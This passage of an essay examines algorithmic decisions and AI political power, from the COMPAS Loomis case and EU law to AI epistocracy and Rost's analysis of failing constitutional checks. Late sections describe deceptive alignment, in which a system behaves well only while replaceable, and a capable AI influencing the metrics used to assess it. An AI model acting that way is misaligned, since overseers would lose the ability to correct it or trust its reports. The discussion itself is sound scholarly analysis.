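The court answered the objection about secrecy by saying that Loomis could see his own answers and the resulting scores, and that outside studies had checked the tool's accuracy. It also required that sentencing judges be given a written warning about the tool's limits, including questions about whether it wrongly labels members of minorities as high-risk more often than others. It answered the objection about individual treatment by saying that there might be a problem if a score were the "determinative factor" in a sentence, but that a judge may consider the score along with other evidence and is free to disagree with it. It also rejected the objection about sex, saying that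 ignoring sex would make the tool less accurate for both men and women.

The court's answer on secrecy is only partly right. Loomis could check his answers for factual errors, but he couldn't check whether the tool gave accurate facts too much weight. A judge also can't easily use a warning that a tool may be biased without knowing how large the bias is or which cases it affects.

The objection about individual treatment fails if it means courts may never reason from what other people have done. Doctors reason this way whenever they estimate a patient's chances, and so does any judge who thinks young men often grow out of crime. A person can fairly ask for a decision that doesn't ignore relevant facts about him, and the court relied on the sentencing judge to supply those facts. But the court's distinction between a score that determines a sentence and one that only informs it is shaky. Scores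 that never change a sentence are useless, and when a score does change one, it was decisive for that defendant, whatever else the judge considered. A judge's freedom to disagree is also a weak safeguard against a bad tool, since judges often override good tools in the wrong cases.

Loomis might have done better to object that the fuller COMPAS assessment covers facts outside a defendant's control, such as whether his parents separated and whether his relatives have been involved in crime. These facts may predict reoffending. But punishment is partly justified by the fact that people who know the law have a fair chance to avoid being punished by choosing how to act, an idea that T. M. Scanlon develops. A defendant couldn't choose whether his parents separated, so their separation shouldn't add years to his prison sentence, however well it predicts reoffending.

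### When nobody is to blame

Suppose a government creates a new payment for people of modest means and must choose between hiring officials to decide the applications and using an AI system that decides alone. Both would make the same number of mistakes, of the same kinds. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) call this case Decision-Procedure Designer. An official who wrongly refuses someone is responsible for the mistake, but if the system does so, perhaps nobody is fully responsible, because the system can't be and the government couldn't have foreseen that particular mistake. This would be a responsibility gap, in which a machine does something that a person would have been responsible for doing, and no person is fully responsible for it.

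Most writers count such gaps against automation, but Munch and colleagues argue that they can also count in its favour. Being responsible for wrongdoing can bring punishment and guilt, and they think it makes the wrongdoer's life worse even when it brings neither. If your daughter and another girl were in hospital after a fight, and you knew that one had attacked and the other had only defended herself, you would hope that your daughter wasn't the attacker, even if no one would ever find out. If an AI system makes the inevitable mistakes, no official has to be responsible for wronging an applicant.

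Munch and colleagues claim only that this is one reason among others. Some philosophers deny that these responsibility gaps exist, since the government chose to use the system and is responsible for what follows, like a drunk driver who chose to drink. The reason is also fairly weak for benefits decisions. An official who makes an honest mistake on poor information has done little that should trouble her conscience, and if she is replaced she may lose a job she values. Automation also takes away the good of being responsible for getting decisions right. Munch and colleagues reply that avoiding wrongdoing can matter more, which is plausible for an official who refuses people out of racism but less so for one who misreads a form.

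Getting the money matters more to an applicant than establishing blame. The government can accept a duty to pay her, investigate the mistake and fix the system without deciding that anyone was at fault, much as a company may have to compensate people for a defective product. If it assigns those duties before it starts using the system, the possibility that nobody is to blame for a mistake seems to matter little to whether it should adopt the system. Otherwise, that possibility is a serious reason against adoption, because each official can blame the software and the applicant has nobody to turn to.

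### What the law requires

European law already guarantees some of this. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

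An organization can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign the result. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that people are entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that providing a complex formula isn't enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests, whereas Loomis received neither such an explanation nor such a review.

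The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many of those used in hiring, credit, public benefits and the courts. These systems must allow effective human oversight, and people seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for these uses.

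Britain inherited Article 22 but has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organizations may generally make significant decisions by software alone, as long as they tell people, let them respond and contest the result, and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. The EU generally prohibits such decisions, with exceptions, but people in both places can usually have a human review the decision.

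### Limits and trade-offs

Some of these claims limit how an office may pursue a gain, and others are reasons to weigh against the gain. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the benefit to other people would be an adequate answer to the person complaining.

Suppose a claimant proves that the system counted her sister's wages as hers, and the office replies that it now makes 300 fewer mistakes a year. That is a reason to keep the system, but not to withhold her money. Paying her takes nothing from the people the system judged correctly. So whatever its error rate, the office must give people a way to prove mistakes and must correct the ones they prove. The ban on lengthening a sentence because of a defendant's family background is a different kind of limit, because respecting it may reduce accuracy, and the court should accept that loss. An emergency can delay a hearing, as the flood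 did, but people are still owed one.

The form of a review is more open to trade-offs. If a second program would catch more mistakes than a human reviewer, a claimant has little reason to insist on a human over a small late payment. The claim to a human decision is stronger for someone facing prison or the loss of a caregiver, if Susienka is right that people in such situations deserve a decision from someone who understands what is at stake.

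The amount of explanation is also open to trade-offs, but comparing error rates before corrections can mislead. Suppose an opaque system wrongly refuses 900 of 10,000 claims, and a simpler one that gives checkable reasons wrongly refuses 950. Suppose also that claimants get half of the mistakes corrected when they have reasons, but only a fifth when they don't. The opaque system then leaves 720 people wrongly refused and the simpler one 475, so in this case the office doesn't have to choose between explanation and accuracy.

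If the opaque system made only 500 mistakes, it would leave 400 people wrongly refused, and the simpler system would leave 75 more. Some claimants might think that getting reasons they can understand doesn't justify the extra refusals, but others might accept them, particularly if they didn't trust the office to report its own error rate honestly.

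## Should systems that decide better be given political power?

A benefits office that buys a more accurate system still answers to a legislature, which created the benefit, sets the budget and can have the system switched off. Suppose a system could also write better laws than any parliament and spend public money more wisely than any cabinet.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes why people might want to give political power to systems that decide better. Police can enforce traffic laws, but an AI could practically control every movement of every vehicle. It could distribute the costs, risks and opportunities of social life in similar detail. According to the paper, if everyone affected had good reason to accept the results, it would be hard to justify not using this power.

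### Rule by the best judge

The philosopher Sean Donahue uses the term "AI epistocracy" for rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (2025), he argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to this version, but he still rejects it.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) divides the reasons against epistocratic approaches into instrumental ones, such as the worry that they will increase inequality, and non-instrumental ones, such as the complaint that they impose values on people whatever the results. If we assume that a system governs better, the instrumental reasons might no longer apply. The same might be true of the argument that a varied crowd of citizens can outthink any expert, because the system is assumed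 to outperform crowds too.

According to the demographic objection, extra votes for the well-informed would give more power to groups that already have advantages. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* finds this objection weak even against human epistocracy. It is weaker still against AI rule, because no group of citizens would outvote another. The objection could apply again, though, if the system's developers came mostly from one group and built in that group's priorities.

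Another worry is that nobody can identify the right rulers. *Finding the Epistocrats* (Kogelmann 2022) discusses how to identify competent voters when competence includes moral knowledge and good motives, which are hard to test. Donahue's definition assumes that people have already found a system that decides better. That assumption is acceptable in a philosophical argument, but a parliament would have to establish that a system decides better before giving it power.

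Estlund objects that knowing best doesn't make anyone the boss. This objection is harder to set aside because Estlund already grants that the expert knows best. Donahue's own objection is a different reason to resist AI rule.

### A people's moral record

Donahue argues that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as a body, adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. Under AI rule, a nurse could still be devoted to her patients, but citizens could no longer argue together about a cruel punishment for years and then abolish it. If the system abolished it for them, the country would be better, but the improvement would not be the citizens' achievement.

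This seems like a real loss. People are proud that their country ended slavery and ashamed that it ever allowed it, and neither feeling would make much sense about a decision that nobody in the country had made. But it is less clear how much the loss should count when lives are at stake.

Suppose 20,000 people a year die preventable deaths under a country's health ministry, and 12,000 would die if a system ran the ministry. Keeping the ministers in charge for the sake of the nation's moral record would mean 8,000 more deaths a year. That record would be a strange justification to offer a man whose daughter was one of the 8,000, since she was too young to vote and would never have shared in the achievement. The nation would also add little to its moral record by knowingly letting her die so that it could keep the chance to save children by its own efforts.

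The objection is stronger when less is at stake. If the system would make people only 1% richer, they could reasonably prefer to run their own affairs.

It also does better when citizens have to carry out the decision themselves. Suppose a parliament must decide whether to send troops to stop a massacre abroad, and the system correctly advises that intervening would save 8,000 lives overall. Citizens have a strong claim to make this decision, since some of them will kill and die because of it. But the people facing the massacre care mainly about being rescued. If parliament listens to the advice, debates it and votes to intervene, the victims are saved and the citizens have achieved something. Saving the victims conflicts with letting citizens decide only if parliament would reject good advice, and then Donahue's objection again has to outweigh 8,000 lives.

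The objection is a good reason to use a superior system as an adviser wherever people will act on its advice. It may also justify leaving some decisions to people, such as those about war and punishment, while the system handles hospital logistics, because a people doesn't need to control everything to have a moral record. But the objection doesn't seem strong enough to justify refusing a system that would certainly save many lives.

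Existing democracies may also give citizens less of this good than Donahue's objection suggests. The philosopher Adam Lovett argues that democracy is valuable partly because it lets citizens govern themselves collectively, and that their ignorance and irrationality undermine this self-government. Voters who don't know what their government did can hardly take credit for it. An AI that held no power might increase their share in the government's achievements by telling them accurately what the government did.

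### The non-delegable core

Zeynep Engin and David Hand proposed a stricter limit in 2025. They argued that there is a "non-delegable core" of government decisions that no algorithm may make, however capable it is. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, develop the idea. The core covers decisions that:

- determine fundamental rights
- exercise coercive power
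- have irreversible consequences
- require moral judgment in context that nobody can fully specify beforehand

Engin and colleagues say a human must take part in making these decisions, and that supervising from a distance or reviewing the results afterwards is not enough. They argue that accountability requires a person who bears responsibility for each use of power and whom the public can punish, remove or overrule. The authority for the decision must also be traceable through an unbroken chain to the people it represents. They regard authorization as a relationship between humans, so they think a chain that ends in an algorithm doesn't lead to anyone who can answer for the decision.

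In the 1970s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued instead that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. A better computer might overcome that objection. Engin and colleagues' claim is about who answers for the decision, so they leave open how good a system's judgment could become.

They respond to three defences of delegation. The first is that people wrote the rules the system follows, so its decisions are really human decisions. They reply that the core includes cases the rule-writers didn't anticipate, which nobody decided in advance. The second is that another AI could check the system. They answer that this lengthens the chain of oversight without ending it in a human. The third, which they take most seriously, is that software can be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this, but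 say it improves what the system does without making anyone answerable for it.

These replies are more convincing about answerability than about taking part in every decision. Engin and colleagues themselves say that a minister traditionally bore responsibility for every decision made under her authority. She can't have taken part in most of them, so perhaps she could answer for a system in the same way. The unfairness of blaming her for decisions she couldn't check is a reason to give her the means to check them and the power to overrule them. It doesn't show that an official must decide each case.

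Engin and colleagues also define the core very broadly. A parking fine is an exercise of coercive power, but few people would object if a camera issued one, as long as drivers could appeal to a person. Engin and colleagues leave the boundary in areas such as welfare and criminal justice to later work.

### Too good to check

Engin and Hand also describe an "accountability-capability paradox". The better a system performs, the stronger the pressure to hand decisions over to it, and the less any human can meaningfully question its answers. An official who always defers to the system has delegated the decision, even if she formally makes it. Improving the system further worsens the problem, so they look to institutional design for a remedy.

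Engin and colleagues illustrate the danger with Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which the government gradually removed human review of automated debt notices. It took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable for hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts. Robodebt shows how review can disappear, but it isn't a case of the paradox, because the scheme decided badly and a competent reviewer could have seen that averaging people's incomes gave the wrong answer. A closer example comes from medicine, where doctors working with an AI that is better than they are tend to replace some of its correct diagnoses with wrong ones.

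Requiring a human to decide therefore means accepting some worse decisions. An official who merely signs adds no accountability, and one who really decides will sometimes overrule a better judgment. Engin and colleagues can accept this, since they never claimed that humans decide better. But they also say that a state fails the public if it declines to use a system that would materially improve people's lives, so they need to say how much worse a decision they would accept in order to have a human make it. They don't give a figure, and it would surely differ between a bail hearing and an epidemic.

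### Power that a parliament can take back

Suppose parliament lets the system run the health ministry for five years, keeps the right to end the arrangement by a simple vote, and answers to voters for the results. For decisions outside the non-delegable core, this arrangement seems to satisfy the demand for a chain of authorization that ends in humans. Democracies already delegate decisions about interest rates to central banks on similar terms. For decisions inside the core, it wouldn't satisfy Engin and colleagues, because members of parliament would be supervising from a distance when the system closed a hospital or confined someone with an infectious disease.

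Parliament's power to revoke a system's authority is only useful if parliament can tell when to use it and can manage without the system afterwards. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains that this works for central banks because legislators have economists on their staff, can see whether inflation is on target, and can replace the bank's leaders. If a system understood the economy far better than anyone in parliament, members would have the same legal powers but would struggle to judge its explanations for poor results.

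Parliament could also lose the ability to take back control gradually. Suppose the health ministry has 1,000 officials who know how to run it without the system, and each year a tenth of those remaining leave and aren't replaced. If it takes 400 to run the ministry, parliament could still take back control after eight years, when about 430 would be left, but not after nine, when there would be about 387. Parliament would still have the legal power to revoke the delegation, but using it would mean closing hospitals. A delegation that parliament can't end without such serious harm should count as irreversible when people decide whether to make it.

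*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises a related problem with using AI instead of voting to work out what the public wants. If people defer to the AI because it is smarter than they are, nobody is qualified to challenge its conclusions, and they have authorized it unconditionally. Voting is a cruder way to learn what people want, but they can see that it treats them as equals.

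Parliament could preserve the option of returning to human management by leaving some hospitals under it. In the earlier example, human management across the country leads to 8,000 extra deaths a year, so keeping a twentieth of hospitals under human control would lead to about 400. That is a lot of deaths to accept, and patients in those hospitals might fairly ask why they should face the extra risk. Officials could instead practise by making decisions on paper, without consulting the system, while hospitals followed the system's decisions. This would cost only salaries, but the officials would never find out how their own choices would have turned out.

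Someone might want a delegation to be hard to revoke, in case voters panic after one bad year and throw out a system that saves thousands of lives. Requiring two votes a year apart would guard against that. A permanent delegation is much harder to defend. Engin and colleagues argue that today's decisions can close off choices for people who had no say in those decisions. Citizens born after a permanent transfer would live under a government that no one they elected could change. They would also have almost no chance of the collective achievement that Donahue values, even if their grandparents had chosen well.

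### Checks that fail together

Rost considers what would happen if a system far more capable than any human institution had limited authority within a constitution. In his example, the system handles a defined task, such as monitoring catastrophic risks. Human institutions may suspend or replace it, and they must renew its mandate periodically. He also assumes it at least tries to do what these institutions ask.

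Even so, he finds that the arrangement fails structurally on four of the six conditions he examines:

| Condition | Problem Rost finds |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can't follow the reasons for decisions |
| Freedom from domination | The system could interfere at will, even if it never does |
| Limited scope | Its success makes people want to extend its role |
| Resilience | If it fails, everything that relies on it fails too |

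Rost thinks better institutions might solve the last two problems, but that the first two need new political theory. He thinks the failures to meet the remaining conditions, accountability and correctability, depend on technical limits that research might overcome.

The system's role could grow even if it never sought more power. A parliament impressed by its work on epidemics might vote to put it in charge of hospitals, and then housing, because bad housing makes people ill. Every vote would be democratic. In an emergency, the system might act beyond its mandate, and parliament would probably approve afterwards because the action worked. The mandate's boundaries are also vague, since almost anything a government does affects public health.

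Rost's most useful point is that normally separate safeguards would all depend on the same ability to understand what the government is doing. Suppose a court, a parliamentary committee and a free press each miss a fifth of a government's serious abuses. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss the same abuse less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). But if they miss abuses only because none of them can understand what the government is doing, they will all miss the same fifth, and adding a fourth body with the same limits wouldn't help.

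In an emergency, the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months to protect the constitution, but not to change it. Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes the institution's success partly to the dictator's limited advantage over other Romans, and to his community's ability to punish him for staying on. A vastly more capable system would not be constrained in these ways, so people would have to rely on its willingness to give up power, or on technical controls that nobody has yet shown to work on such a capable system.

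Critics could object that Rost judges AI rule by standards that democratic theorists designed for human rulers, so it was bound to fail. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, though central banks mostly meet the standard for accountability. That is a fair answer, but his pessimism about legitimacy also depends on the system's reasons being impossible for humans to understand, not just hidden. People can often check an answer that they couldn't have found themselves. For example, a brilliant plan for preventing floods might be easy to follow once somebody has drawn it. It is uncertain how often this is true of good policy, and it is probably least true of decisions that depend on forecasting how millions of people will react.

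Rost suggests that several systems with different objectives could check one another, which would reduce reliance on any single system. Engin and colleagues are right that this wouldn't make a human accountable for the decisions, but it might still catch bad ones.

### Why the forecast gets weaker

All this assumes that the system would govern better. A county can test whether a bail tool makes better decisions by comparing thousands of hearings. Testing whether a system would govern a country better is much harder, because a country can't randomly assign its next ten years to a parliament or an AI. If parliament rejects a law the system proposes, nobody sees what the law would have done.

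Rare disasters are the hardest risk to test for. Suppose people want to be 95% confident that the chance of the system making a catastrophic decision, such as starting a ruinous war, is below 1% a year. They would need about 300 years of government without one. Ten countries could provide thirty years each, but if they all used the same software, one flaw could affect every country, and their records would count for much less than 300 separate years. People could learn more quickly from trials in a few cities, but those trials wouldn't show whether the system would start a war, because cities don't have armies.

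There is also no agreed measure of good government comparable to crashes per million miles, which nearly everyone wants to reduce. Suppose a system would raise typical incomes by 8% and cut crime by a fifth, but only by tracking everyone's movements. Some people would call that better government and others tyranny, and more data wouldn't settle the disagreement. *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (Innerarity, 2023) likewise challenges the idea that AI could take charge of politics once it had better data and more computing power. The problem is smaller where people share a goal, such as reducing deaths in an epidemic, because it is much clearer what a forecast of a better outcome means.

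Even an agreed measure may not stay reliable. Rost points out that a highly capable system could anticipate how people will assess it and influence the figures they use. It might also be the only one able to tell whether those figures still measured what people cared about, so people would have to rely on its own assessment of its performance.

People would also need to know the system's goal. A system whose goal is to serve the public and one that behaves well only while people can replace it might have identical records for years. The difference would appear once nobody could remove them, when it would be too late to choose again. Good behavior while a system can be replaced is therefore only weak evidence of how it would behave if its power were permanent.

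AI safety researchers call this possibility deceptive alignment, and current methods for ruling it out are limited. According to Rost, researchers can now look inside large models, but their methods identify individual features without explaining the model's decisions, and weaker supervisors can only partly oversee stronger models. He adds that the field is moving fast, so some of these problems may be easier than they look. A country would need them solved before it handed over power it couldn't take back.

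### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of AI companies have begun to argue about this in public. Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported in Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once an AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it take control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare such a handover to driverless cars.

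Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over "life-critical" decisions, though society would need time to adapt. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. A spokesperson for Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

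Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he didn't address his earlier remarks.

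Anthropic's CEO opposes AI governing a society but distinguishes this from AI completing tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). He said that giving AI more agency in such tasks was clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives, though it might make sense to slow or stop some uses.

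The distinction is sensible and fits his examples well. An AI that designs a cancer drug has no power over patients, who can wait for the trials and refuse the drug. The comparison with driverless cars supports delegating tasks like this much better than it supports AI government, because drivers and pedestrians mostly agree about what a safe journey is and a regulator can take the cars off the road.

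"Life-critical" decisions can be tasks or exercises of power. Estimating which patients would survive with a ventilator is a task, while deciding who gets the last one is an exercise of power over all of them. A benefits system exercises power even as it completes a task, because claimants have to live with the result.

Handing over enough separate tasks to AI can also amount to handing over government. Engin and colleagues argue that individually harmless decisions can have combined effects that no single review would reveal, and they want an institution that can monitor and correct those effects. If a state automated its tax assessments, then its benefits and then its hospital budgets, each step might be reasonable and parliament might approve every one. Citizens could still end up under something close to AI rule, though no one had proposed it, unless parliament also tracked how many of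 those tasks people could take back.
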